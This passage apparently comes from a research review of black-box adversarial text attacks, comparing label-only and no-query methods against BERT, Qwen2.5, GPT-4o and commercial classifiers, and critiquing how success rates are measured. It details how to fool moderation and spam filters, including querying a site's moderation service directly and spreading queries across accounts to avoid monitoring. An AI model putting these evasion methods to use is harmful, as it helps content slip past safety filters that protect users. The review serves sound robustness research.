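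Heavily edited texts can be nearly unreadable. One MR sentence praises a film that "manages to escape the shackles" of its own clichés. With 100 queries, LeapAttack changed the quoted words to "stewardship to leakage the shackles". In a human study with the same query limit, people gave the original label to only 65.2% of the MR sentences that HQA-Attack had altered. HQA-Attack's figure was 87.4% in the study by Liu and colleagues, whose main experiments allowed 1,000 queries. The two studies also used different judges and sentences, so the query limit may not explain the whole gap.

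### LBA: sampling instead of step-by-step repair

Guo and colleagues blame the older attacks' heavy use of queries on greedy search. Their own attack, LBA, can return to any position that the random start changed. It borrows from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution by taking random steps and accepting some of them. At each step LBA puts a random synonym at a random changed position, which turns the current text x* into a candidate x'. It then calculates an acceptance rate:

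α = min(1, [π(x') g(x* | x')] / [π(x*) g(x' | x*)]).

The function π rates how promising a text is, and g adjusts for the change in similarity. LBA accepts the candidate if α is larger than a random number between 0 and a preset β. For example, if β is 1, the g terms cancel, and π is 0.20 for the current text and 0.15 for the candidate, then α is 0.75 and LBA accepts the candidate three times out of four. Occasionally accepting a worse text helps the search escape dead ends.

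LBA can calculate α without the target, and it queries the target only on candidates it accepts, so it uses no queries on unpromising ones. This is probably the most important way it reduces queries.

The rating π(x') is the product of two numbers. The first estimates how much the changed position matters. LBA counts how often each position has appeared in successful edits and converts the count f(j) for position j into a weight:

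A = exp(f(j)) / Σₜ exp(f(t)).

A position with five more successes than another gets e⁵, or about 148, times its weight, so a few early successes can steer the rest of the search. The second number combines similarity (weighted 0.25), the reduction in edit rate (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10). As printed, the perplexity term rises with perplexity, which would reward clumsier text. This is probably a slip, since perplexity fell in the paper's tests when grammar and perplexity had more weight.

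LBA is only loosely a Metropolis–Hastings method. In the standard version, g(x' | x*) is the probability of proposing x' from x*. LBA proposes positions and synonyms at random, so the two g terms should roughly cancel, but Guo and colleagues calculate them from similarity instead. We therefore have to judge LBA's performance by experiment.

The table shows results against BERT at the smallest and largest budgets. Each success rate applies to all five label-only attacks tested, and no limit on the edit rate is stated.

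| Test set | Queries | Success rate | LBA's edit rate | Lowest edit rate of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

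LBA's lead is largest when queries are scarce and narrows as the other attacks get more queries to repair their texts. On MR with 150 queries, LBA and HQA-Attack both had an average similarity of about 0.874.

GPT-4o was harder to fool. With 50 queries per MR sentence, the random start succeeded on 71.7% of sentences, and LBA changed 19.8% of the words. With 200 queries per Yelp review, the random start succeeded on 50.7% of reviews, and LBA changed 22.3% of the words, or about 34 in an average review, compared with 31.4% for the best of the other attacks. Guo and colleagues list the version as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", the name of a smaller text-to-speech model, so it's unclear which model they attacked.

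### Working outward from the original text

An attacker could avoid the repair stage by starting with the original text and changing only important words, as score-based attacks do. Those words are still hard to find using only labels. LimeAttack finds them with LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions.

LIME hides several words at once. Hiding one word rarely changes the label, but hiding a random handful sometimes does. LimeAttack makes as many masked versions as the text has words, gets the target's label for each, and fits a linear model

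g = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ · 1[word i is present].

The coefficient θᵢ becomes the importance of word i. If 4 of 20 masked versions change the label and "great" is missing from all four, "great" gets a large coefficient. But if none of the versions changes the label, all the coefficients are zero and the ranking is arbitrary. This is most likely for long texts with many clues to the right answer. The number of masked versions also grows with the text, so a 152-word review would take 152 queries for the ranking alone.

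Zhu and colleagues weight each version by exp(−d²/σ²), with σ = 25, intending to favour those that resemble the original. As printed, d is the cosine similarity instead of a distance, which would favour the least similar versions. The mistake hardly matters, because with σ that large the weights only range from 0.998 to 1.

LimeAttack then replaces words in order of importance, keeping ten altered versions at a time. Without scores, it can't measure which versions are closest to changing the label. A version very similar to the original is good text but may be far from succeeding. LimeAttack therefore chooses roughly a third of the ten from the most similar versions, a third from the least similar and a third at random.

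Liang and colleagues designed PivotAttack, which also starts from the original text but looks for groups of words. They object that LimeAttack scores words separately and often picks function words. In "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", LimeAttack chose "it" and "even" (which appears later in the sentence), while PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist", which express the praise only in combination.

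PivotAttack calls such a group a pivot set. A set S qualifies if the prediction usually survives when the attack keeps S and hides other words at random. The probability of survival is

p_S = P(f(z) = f(x)),

where z is a randomly masked version of x that still contains S. PivotAttack looks for the smallest set with p_S of at least 0.85, adding one word at a time. For the MR phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great", finds that this isn't enough, and adds "character".

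Measuring p_S accurately for every possible set would take too many queries, so PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler decides which slot machines to try. Each candidate set is a machine and each query is one try. The attack keeps an upper and a lower bound on p_S for every set. It uses its next queries on the two sets that are hardest to separate, which are the one above the threshold with the smallest lower bound and the one below it with the largest upper bound.

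The algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set's p_S is within ε of the best. Liang and colleagues set δ to 0.85 and ε to 0.9, so the guarantee is at least a 15% chance of being within 0.9 of the best. This is almost meaningless, because p_S always lies between 0 and 1. The loose settings save queries, but they reduce the method to a heuristic.

The search for a pivot set may use up to 80% of the query budget. PivotAttack then replaces the pivot words, choosing substitutes that keep the text most similar to the original. It also limits the edit rate to

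h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm/L),

where B_rm is the number of queries left and L is the length of the text. The limit tightens as queries run out.

The table gives results for 100 queries per text, with edit rates in brackets. HyGloadAttack and VIWHard are two other label-only attacks. HyGloadAttack uses a random start, and VIWHard finds important words with a separate model that the attacker trains.

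| Target and test set | Clean accuracy | PivotAttack | Best of the other seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 96.5% | 9.7% (1.0%) | HyGloadAttack, 9.7% (2.1%) |
| BERT, Yahoo | 79.1% | 39.7% (1.9%) | VIWHard, 39.0% (2.0%) |
| BERT, MR | 85.0% | 47.5% (5.9%) | HyGloadAttack, 41.3% (5.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 untrained for the task, Yahoo | 23.7% | 93.5% (1.1%) | TextHacker, 93.1% (4.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yahoo | 64.0% | 46.2% (1.2%) | HyGloadAttack, 45.8% (2.9%) |
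| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yelp | 98.3% | 3.9% (1.6%) | LimeAttack and TextHacker, 3.7% (2.0% and 2.3%) |

PivotAttack's lead in success rate is often under one percentage point, but the attack usually changes fewer words on long texts. Choosing the right words also matters less than you would expect from its design. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words, the success rate against WordLSTM fell only from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR.

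The Yahoo results suggest a problem with how these success rates were calculated. The untrained Qwen2.5 got 76.3% of the questions wrong before any attack, and all eight attacks scored between 82.7% and 93.5%. Liang and colleagues say they follow the metrics of Zhu and colleagues, whose printed formula divides the number of wrong answers after the attack by the number of all texts, which would count the target's original mistakes as successes. If Liang and colleagues did the same, PivotAttack changed 17.2 correct answers per 100 questions, or 73% of those the model first got right. The rate would be 16% for the fine-tuned model and about 6% for BERT on Yelp. Every success rate in their main results is higher than the share of texts the target had already misclassified, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it.

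### Running several attacks in turn

Different label-only attacks succeed on different texts, so an attacker can try another when the first fails. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, look for the best sequence of three from a pool of seven. They tested sequences on 100 MR sentences with BERT as the target, looking for a high success rate and few edits, and chose

HQA-Attack → VIWHard → TextHacker.

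Like HQA-Attack, TextHacker begins with random replacements, but it uses earlier label changes to learn which words matter. Each attack in the chain restarts from the original text and may use only the queries left over from earlier attacks. Chen, Xiao and Liang then used the same chain on other targets and test sets.

The chain was chosen with a genetic search because testing every sequence was considered impractical. But there are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences, and a genetic search with 30 sequences per generation for 10 generations can make more evaluations than testing them all.

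For the results below, each attack could use up to 1,000 queries and change at most 10% of the words, and it had to keep similarity at 0.9 or more.

| Target and test set | OASIS | HQA-Attack alone |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| DistilBERT, Yahoo | 61.2% | 55.6% |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 44.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yelp | 64.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yahoo | 56.5% | 55.8% |
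| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, SST-2 | 42.0% | 37.5% |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. HQA-Attack evidently accounts for most of the successes on these targets. The later attacks helped much more on the untrained Qwen2.5, where HQA-Attack succeeded on only 16.1% of Yelp reviews and OASIS on 40.1%. Even so, LimeAttack alone reached 38.3%.

The order of attacks in a chain can matter a great deal. VIWHard followed by HQA-Attack and then TextHoaxer succeeded on only 27.3% of Yahoo questions against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, about half the success rate of HQA-Attack alone. VIWHard probably used up queries that HQA-Attack needed.

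One result casts doubt on OASIS's smaller gains. Running HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack (another label-only method) in a chain succeeded on 49.5% of the same questions, compared with 55.8% for HQA-Attack alone. HQA-Attack went first with the full budget, so the chain should have done at least as well. Either the settings differed or results vary by several points between runs, and many of OASIS's gains are smaller than that variation.

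### Why results from different papers don't line up

OASIS's 75.1% can't be compared directly with PivotAttack's 9.7% on Yelp, because OASIS had ten times as many queries and a different target. LeapAttack's results on Yelp, reported in four of the papers, show how much the conditions matter.

| Experiment | Target | Queries | Limits on the text | Success rate | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
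| Liang and colleagues | BERT | 100 | limit on the edit rate | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | 200 | none stated | 97.1% | 23.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT | 1,000 | none stated | about 99% | 9.9% |
| Chen, Xiao and Liang | DistilBERT | 1,000 | at most 10% of words changed, similarity at least 0.9 | 52.0% | 4.3% |

The success rate jumps from 6.1% to 97.1% mainly because Guo and colleagues count a text as a success even if the attack ran out of queries before repairing it, whereas Liang and colleagues count only lightly edited texts. Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 queries can't explain so large a difference. A larger budget raises the success rate when edits are limited, because the attack has more queries to bring its text within the limit. Without a limit, the success rate is high from the start, and a larger budget mostly improves the text.

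How researchers count successes can matter more than the query budget. Liang and colleagues report that TextHacker succeeded on 93.1% of Yahoo questions against the untrained Qwen2.5 with 100 queries. Chen, Xiao and Liang report 14.2% for the same attack, model and test set with 1,000 queries. They count only questions that the model had answered correctly and reject texts below their similarity threshold.

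## What deployed systems reveal, and attacks that send no queries

The assumption that attackers can see a model's scores is more realistic for some commercial services than for others. Some classification services give scores to every customer, while some of OpenAI's strongest language models return only text. Liu and colleagues' claim that most commercial services hide their scores is too broad.

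### Which services return scores

OpenAI's moderation service checks text for 13 categories of harmful content, such as harassment and graphic violence. For each category it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1, so anyone who calls it has score access. Customers can use the scores, for example, to decide which posts to send to a human reviewer. In *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, Yu, Chen and He (2024) ran PWWS and particle swarm search against Amazon's sentiment service. Both attacks need scores, so that service must return them too.

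When a developer uses a general language model as a classifier, the model replies with a label, and the nearest thing to a class score is the label's log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. OpenAI's *Create a model response* still lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but not every model supplies them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have turned off reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return text without log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, which implies that they still offer log-probabilities in that mode.

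Developers have met similar limits on older models. One forum user, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since the first, o1-preview. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and got the log-probability of each token the model chose, but asking for several alternatives sometimes caused a server error. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted log-probabilities to measure confidence in class labels and got an empty list whenever the model had to answer in a fixed format. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash returned an error for a user in *Get logprobs at output token level*.

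The GPT-6 guide doesn't explain the restriction. Log-probabilities would probably help an attacker less with a reasoning model anyway. By the time the model writes the label, its reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the label's probability is close to 1.

When a model does supply log-probabilities, the log-probability of the answer it gives is enough to guide an attack. If an edit lowers the log-probability of "positive" from −0.01 to −0.36, the probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.70. The attacker doesn't need the probabilities of the other labels, because the search ends as soon as the model outputs one of them.

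An attacker can sometimes get scores for a system that shows none. A website that filters posts with OpenAI's moderation service may show its users only whether a post appears. Someone who knows which service the site uses can call it directly and use the scores to prepare the post. The site may apply its own thresholds, and OpenAI warns that scores may shift as it upgrades the model, so the post might not get the same result on the site. Attackers can also ask a language model to state its confidence.

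### What queries cost, and whether anyone notices

The moderation service is free, though OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* mentions rate limits. Li and Yang's estimate for Google's text classifier is also low, at $0.50 to $1 per 1,000 queries. Strong language models cost more. APIYI, a reseller, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output, presumably per million tokens. If each query uses 100 tokens of input and 200 of output, mostly for reasoning, then 1,000 queries cost about $11. An attacker could afford that for one important text, but a spammer with 1,000 messages would pay $11,000 at 1,000 queries per message.

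Rate limits mostly just slow attacks down. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024 that ChatGPT limited to 50 messages a day. At that rate, an attack with 1,000 queries would take 20 days.

Yu and colleagues argue that a provider who notices too many queries in a short time can block the attacker, and *Q-FAKER* makes the same point. This is plausible because a provider could compare each customer's recent inputs and find the near-copies that a leave-one-out ranking produces. But people revising a draft or testing a prompt also send near-copies, and an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. Neither paper measures how often a monitor would catch an attack or how many ordinary customers it would flag by mistake.

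*Q-FAKER* measures whether a detector can recognise a single altered text. On a set of Amazon reviews, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of altered texts it finds, was 82.1% for BERT-Attack, 55.0% for TextFooler and 51.8% for the paper's own attack. A monitor that looked for runs of similar queries would have much more evidence to use, so these figures are of little use for estimating the risk of sending such queries.

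### Tests on commercial classifiers

Liu and colleagues tried three label-only attacks on the text classifiers of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. They used 100 MR sentences of at least 20 words and allowed 350 queries for each. The cells show similarity to the original (0 to 100), edit rate and perplexity.

| Attack | Google Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | 81.8, 7.12%, 244 | 83.4, 6.18%, 255 |
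| TextHoaxer | 76.1, 7.18%, 253 | 78.3, 6.19%, 261 |
| LeapAttack | 73.2, 10.70%, 295 | 77.7, 7.20%, 285 |

HQA-Attack's texts were about five points more similar to the originals than TextHoaxer's, but the two attacks changed almost the same number of words. The edit rates are lower than HQA-Attack's 11.1% against BERT on MR, at least partly because these sentences are longer. The test shows that label-only attacks can produce lightly edited texts against commercial classifiers, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often the attacks succeeded against either service.

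Yu and colleagues report successful attacks on Amazon's sentiment service, though they tested only 50 MR sentences. Their strongest attack, which combines a few queries with word preferences learned in advance, succeeded on 96% of them. PWWS and particle swarm search also succeeded often but used roughly 500 and 1,500 queries per sentence, respectively.

### Transfer from a substitute

No-query attacks depend on transfer, where a text built to fool a substitute model also fools the target. Transfer can work because models trained for the same task learn many of the same cues. If two sentiment classifiers both rely heavily on the word "moving", replacing it may mislead both.

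Attacks built on a substitute model lose much of their success against the target. When Yu and colleagues ran PWWS on an ALBERT classifier (ALBERT is a lighter version of BERT), the altered MR sentences fooled ALBERT 94.4% of the time but BERT only 33.5%. One likely reason is that PWWS stops as soon as the substitute's label changes, so its texts lie just past the substitute's decision boundary. A target with a slightly different boundary can still classify them correctly. Attacks meant to transfer therefore have to push texts further past the boundary, which usually means changing more of the text.

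### VDBA: substitutes built from the texts themselves

Most substitutes learn from labelled data for the target's task. VDBA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, needs only the texts that the attacker wants to alter, without labels. It works as follows:

1. A pre-trained model turns each text into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into two groups.
2. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
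3. The attacker splits each group again and trains more classifiers on the smaller groups, for a total of eight substitutes.
4. Five existing attacks, including HotFlip, BAE and particle swarm search, alter the text against every substitute. This gives up to 40 candidates.
5. VDBA drops candidates that lower the substitute's probability by less than 0.35 or have a similarity below 0.85. It gives each of the rest the score

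s = 3 × (fall in the substitute's probability) + (similarity to the original)

and sends the target the candidate with the highest score.

A candidate with a fall of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 2.70, so it beats one with a fall of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.98, which scores 2.18.

Wang and colleagues justify the two groups with an analogy. If an altered picture of a corgi no longer looks like a dog, it no longer looks like a corgi either. Likewise, pushing a text out of a broad group should also push it out of the narrower class that the target uses. This holds only if the groups match the target's classes. Clustering film reviews could separate comedies from thrillers just as easily as positive reviews from negative ones, and a review can move between comedies and thrillers without any change in the opinion it expresses.

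They also prove that, under an independence assumption, adding substitutes makes it more likely that one of them has a higher chance of success than any given substitute. But the attacker sends only one text and can't check which candidate works, so a good candidate in the pool isn't enough.

The main tests use SST5, a set of film-review sentences rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and Emotion, a set of Twitter messages in six classes. With all the test texts available for clustering, VDBA succeeded on 52.1% of SST5 sentences against DistilBERT and 45.0% against RoBERTa. On Emotion, it succeeded on 43.2% and 42.1%, respectively. Average similarity was about 0.95. Against GPT-4o, the success rate was 35.4% on SST5 and 27.7% on Emotion.

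These rates are the highest in the test, but Wang and colleagues limited the rival attacks to 35 queries per text. TextFooler averaged 166 queries on MR sentences against BERT. The paper refers to results without the limit but doesn't include them.

The number of classes also affects the success rate. On a five-point scale, an edit that moves a prediction from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success. Wang and colleagues used VDBA to attack RoBERTa models trained on other sentiment data. It succeeded on 33.8% of SST5 sentences against a model with three classes and 85.7% against one with 28. Success against the two-class models common in this field could be lower than either figure.

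It's also unclear how much the substitute models contribute. With only five texts to cluster instead of 2,210, VDBA still succeeded on 45.3% of SST5 sentences against DistilBERT. A classifier trained on five texts can hardly have learned much about opinions, so many of these successes may come from edits that would change any model's prediction. The paper doesn't test this by comparing VDBA with random synonym swaps at the same similarity. It also reports no fluency measure or human ratings.

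### Q-faker: rewriting the second half

The attack in *Q-FAKER* assumes that the attacker knows the target's task and has another labelled dataset for it. To attack a spam filter trained on one collection of emails, for example, the attacker trains a substitute model on a different collection. The substitute is GPT-2 with one added layer of about 1,000 parameters, and training adjusts only that layer.

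Q-faker then keeps the first half of the text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Before each new token, it makes ten small changes to GPT-2's internal state in the direction that raises the substitute's loss, which steers the model towards words that the substitute will misjudge. This is a form of controlled generation, in which a second signal steers a language model as it writes. To keep the text fluent, Q-faker draws each token from a mixture of the original probabilities p and the steered probabilities p̃:

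p_mix ∝ p^(1−λ) × p̃^λ, with λ = 0.97.

At this setting the original model has little influence. For example, if the original model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the steered model gives it 0.10, the product is still 0.087 before rescaling.

Much of Q-faker's success may come from replacing half of the text, and the steering seems to matter less. In a test on toxic comments, raising λ improved the success rate only slightly. Keeping less of the original text also improved it, but sharply reduced similarity.

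Q-faker's success rate varied widely by task. Against BERT classifiers that detect sensitive company information, it succeeded on 54.6% of texts in one dataset and 43.3% in another. Against two spam filters, it succeeded on only 5.1% and 0.7%. The emails averaged more than 300 words, so the unchanged first half still gave a filter plenty of evidence.

The rival attacks could make at most ten queries per text, and nearly all of them scored close to zero, as expected given that TextFooler needs about 300 queries just to rank the words of such an email. The paper's comparison with CT-GAT, a no-query attack from 2023, is more informative. CT-GAT trains a model with 406 million parameters on 1.5 million altered texts from other attacks. With up to ten attempts per text, it succeeded on 4.1% and 10.0% of the sensitive-information texts and 1.1% and 0.2% of the spam.

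Another test compares the attacks more fairly. The query-based attacks could query a BERT substitute until they succeeded, and their texts were then tested on a separate target, a convolutional network. Q-faker fooled the target on 64.6% of texts in one of the sensitive-information sets, against 33.8% for BERT-Attack, and on 23.5% of spam emails, against 17.7%. The two tied at 49.4% on one set of toxic comments. The comparison is still uneven, because Q-faker could rewrite half the text while BERT-Attack swapped words.

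Q-faker's texts read smoothly. On Amazon reviews, their average perplexity was 26, compared with 194 for PWWS and 1,281 for BERT-Attack, and they contained slightly fewer grammatical errors than the originals. They are weaker at preserving meaning. In one example, the original sentence says two people "were part of enrons office of the chairman", while the altered version places them in "the same enrons group". This omits the office they belonged to, which may have been the sensitive part.

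Four people rated 50 pairs from each of two datasets. They correctly classified 82% of the altered sensitive-information texts, compared with 84% of the originals, and 94% of the altered spam, compared with 97%. But they rated meaning preservation at only 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5, below the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues require of an altered text. The two sets of toxic comments are more concerning because their average similarity was only 0.53 and 0.57. Comments in the first set are about 14 words long, so replacing the second half could easily remove the insult, which would make "harmless" the correct label.

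### ABP: learning which swaps work

Yu and colleagues assume the most knowledge of the three. They run PWWS on about 10,000 training texts and record which swaps it makes. From these records they calculate a score for replacing word w with its synonym v, which they call the adversarial boosting preference, or ABP:

A(w, v) = [N(w, v) / N(w)] × I(w, v),

where N(w) is how often w occurs, N(w, v) is how often PWWS replaced it with v, and I(w, v) is the average fall in the correct label's score after that swap. Each class has its own table of scores, since an attacker will want to replace "good" in positive reviews and "bad" in negative ones.

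In an invented example, "moving" occurs 200 times in positive reviews. PWWS replaces it with "stirring" 40 times, with an average fall of 0.30, and with "touching" 10 times, with an average fall of 0.50. Multiplying each word's share of the 200 occurrences by its average fall gives 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 for "stirring" and 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 for "touching", so the attacker will use "stirring".

The no-query version, ABPfree, ranks the words of a new text by their best score and replaces the top quarter. The table compares its success rates on MR sentences with those of PWWS, which are listed first in each cell. Rows give the model used to build the attack, and columns give the target. LSTM is an older type of network.

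| Built on | BERT | ALBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.9%, 68.3% | 40.6%, 57.5% | 39.7%, 49.7% |
| ALBERT | 33.5%, 48.2% | 94.4%, 78.6% | 38.0%, 51.5% |
| LSTM | 22.8%, 44.7% | 33.2%, 56.3% | 98.5%, 84.6% |

The diagonal figures are no-query results only in a narrow sense, because the scores come from attacking the target itself. PWWS needed 398 queries per MR sentence against BERT, so running it on the 9,662 training texts would take about 3.8 million queries. The other cells are the fair test, and in them ABPfree succeeded on 45% to 58% of sentences. It transferred better than PWWS in every case, but it replaces up to 25% of the words, while PWWS changed about 11%.

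The substitutes in this table were trained on the same MR data as the targets. Scores from other data can also work if the texts are similar. With scores learned on SST-2, ABPfree fooled a BERT classifier on 68.2% of MR sentences, almost the same rate as with scores learned on MR. With scores learned on the much longer IMDB reviews, the rate was 47.0%.

Ten volunteers judged 70.8% of ABPfree's sentences natural, compared with 86.5% of the originals. Two older no-query attacks, which put the same few words in front of every text, scored 15.2% and 38.1%. The volunteers did not judge whether the sentences kept their original meaning. In the paper's example, "Oliveira seems to pursue silent film representation" became "Oliveira ostensibly to pursue silent film representation", which has no main verb.

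### How the no-query attacks compare

The table sets the no-query results beside the best query-based attack in the same paper.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Target and test set | Success with no queries | Best query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDBA | the texts to attack | DistilBERT, SST5 | 52.1% | 46.1%, at most 35 queries |
| VDBA | the texts to attack | RoBERTa, Emotion | 42.1% | 37.7%, at most 35 queries |
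| Q-faker | the task and another dataset for it | BERT, sensitive information | 54.6% | 2.5%, at most 10 queries |
| Q-faker | the task and another dataset for it | BERT, spam | 5.1% | 0.1%, at most 10 queries |
| ABPfree, built on ALBERT | the target's training data | BERT, MR | 48.2% | 99.4%, 1,726 queries on average |

VDBA and Q-faker outperform only attacks that use very few queries. In the last row, the competing attack could query freely and succeeded about twice as often.

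Far fewer than 1,726 queries are enough to improve on an attack that sends none. Yu and colleagues also tested a version of their attack that replaces words in the order ABP suggests and checks the target's label after each swap. With scores learned from the BERT target itself, this version succeeded on 85.2% of MR sentences, compared with 68.3% for ABPfree. It used an average of three queries and changed 15.1% of the words. Some of the gain comes from allowing the attack to replace more than a quarter of the words when necessary. Checking the label also lets the attacker stop as soon as the attack works, so most texts need fewer changes.

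With further searching and a step that undoes unnecessary changes, the full attack succeeded on 89.3% of sentences, using 25 queries per sentence and changing 11.9% of the words. PWWS had about the same success rate but used 398 queries per sentence and had access to the target's scores. If the attacker has to learn the word scores by querying the target, the 373 queries saved per sentence offset the training queries only after about 10,300 attacks.

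## The case that success is bought with damaged text

An attack can damage a text by changing its meaning or by making it clumsy. If the meaning changes, the target's new answer may be correct, or the attacker's message may be lost, so the attack has failed even if it counts as a success. If the text is only clumsy, the attack may still work, depending on who reads it. Several teams have asked people to check altered texts for both kinds of damage. Their estimates of how many texts keep their meaning range from about 1% to 93%, partly because the teams define meaning differently.

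### Stricter rules for the same attack

Morris and colleagues examined texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and that the genetic attack had altered to fool an LSTM. For each attack and test set, they took 100 successful texts and had ten people compare each one with its original and rate how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average rating was 3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below the required 4. For example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

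By LanguageTool's count, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's also had more grammatical errors than the originals. Many were mistakes that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, "a" or "an" came before a plural word 294 times, compared with 20 in the originals.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search. They asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues report 0.7. With the word limit in place, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity and had people rate 100 texts from each. They set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98, the level at which judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They measured sentence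 similarity with a BERT-based encoder, so this minimum isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's. The new version also rejects any edit that adds a grammar error according to LanguageTool.

The table shows results against BERT with TextFooler's rules (left of each arrow) and the stricter rules (right).

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, out of 5 | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 3.37 → 4.18 | not rated | not rated |
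| Texts with added grammar errors | 52.8% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% | 28.3% → 0% | 26.7% → 0% | 20.1% → 0% |
| Success rate | 85.0% → 13.9% | 93.2% → 5.3% | 86.6% → 10.6% | 94.5% → 7.2% | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The ratings rose to about 4, though the Yelp average was still just under 4. The ratings are rough, since on average only five or six of the ten judges gave a text the same rating.

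To see which rule mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table gives the success rates.

| Rule removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

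The grammar check made a difference of less than two points, so TextFooler could have avoided the errors LanguageTool detects and still succeeded almost as often. But it needed loosely related words. Without the word limit, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews even though every altered review had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, probably because a few changed words barely affect the embedding of a long review.

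Requiring even a low minimum word similarity greatly reduces the success rate of attacks that have no such limit. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, set the minimum at only 0.5. On AG News, this cut BERT-Attack's success rate from 79.4% to 20.7% and PWWS's from 65.0% to 16.4%.

### Better search or looser rules?

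Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than was originally reported for the genetic attack, but the two attacks differed in both search method and rules. To separate the two effects, Morris and colleagues ran each search under each set of rules, on 1,000 MR sentences with BERT as the target.

| Rules | TextFooler's greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1%, 77 queries | 95.0%, 3,226 queries |
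| Stricter | 10.6%, 27 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |

Switching the search method changed the success rate by 3.9 points under TextFooler's rules and 1.4 points under the stricter ones. Switching the rules changed it by 80.5 points for the greedy search and 83.0 points for the genetic search. The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of rules, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser rules. Looser rules probably also explain at least part of the wide gap between the two attacks in Li and colleagues' results.

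The search method also has a small effect compared with the differences between experiments. For TextFooler attacking BERT on MR, the figure is 91.1% here and 86.6% in the first table. The lower figure matches Jin and colleagues' own result, so the two figures probably come from separately trained BERT models.

The experiment covers only two searches and one source of synonyms, and a better source might offer more words that pass the strict limits. But the result means that a gain of a few points in success rate is weak evidence for a new search method unless the methods are compared under identical rules.

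### How much of the meaning survives

Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether individual word swaps preserved the meaning, where 5 stood for "somewhat agree". They collected 100 pairs of original and substitute words from each of four attacks, and another 100 pairs that they showed within an 11-word extract from the text.

| Attack | Average rating, word pair alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
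|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS scored much lower in context, probably because WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE had the worst ratings, even though it required higher sentence similarity than the other attacks.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in a text would be acceptable. If p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps that people accept, then

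P(all swaps acceptable) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ.

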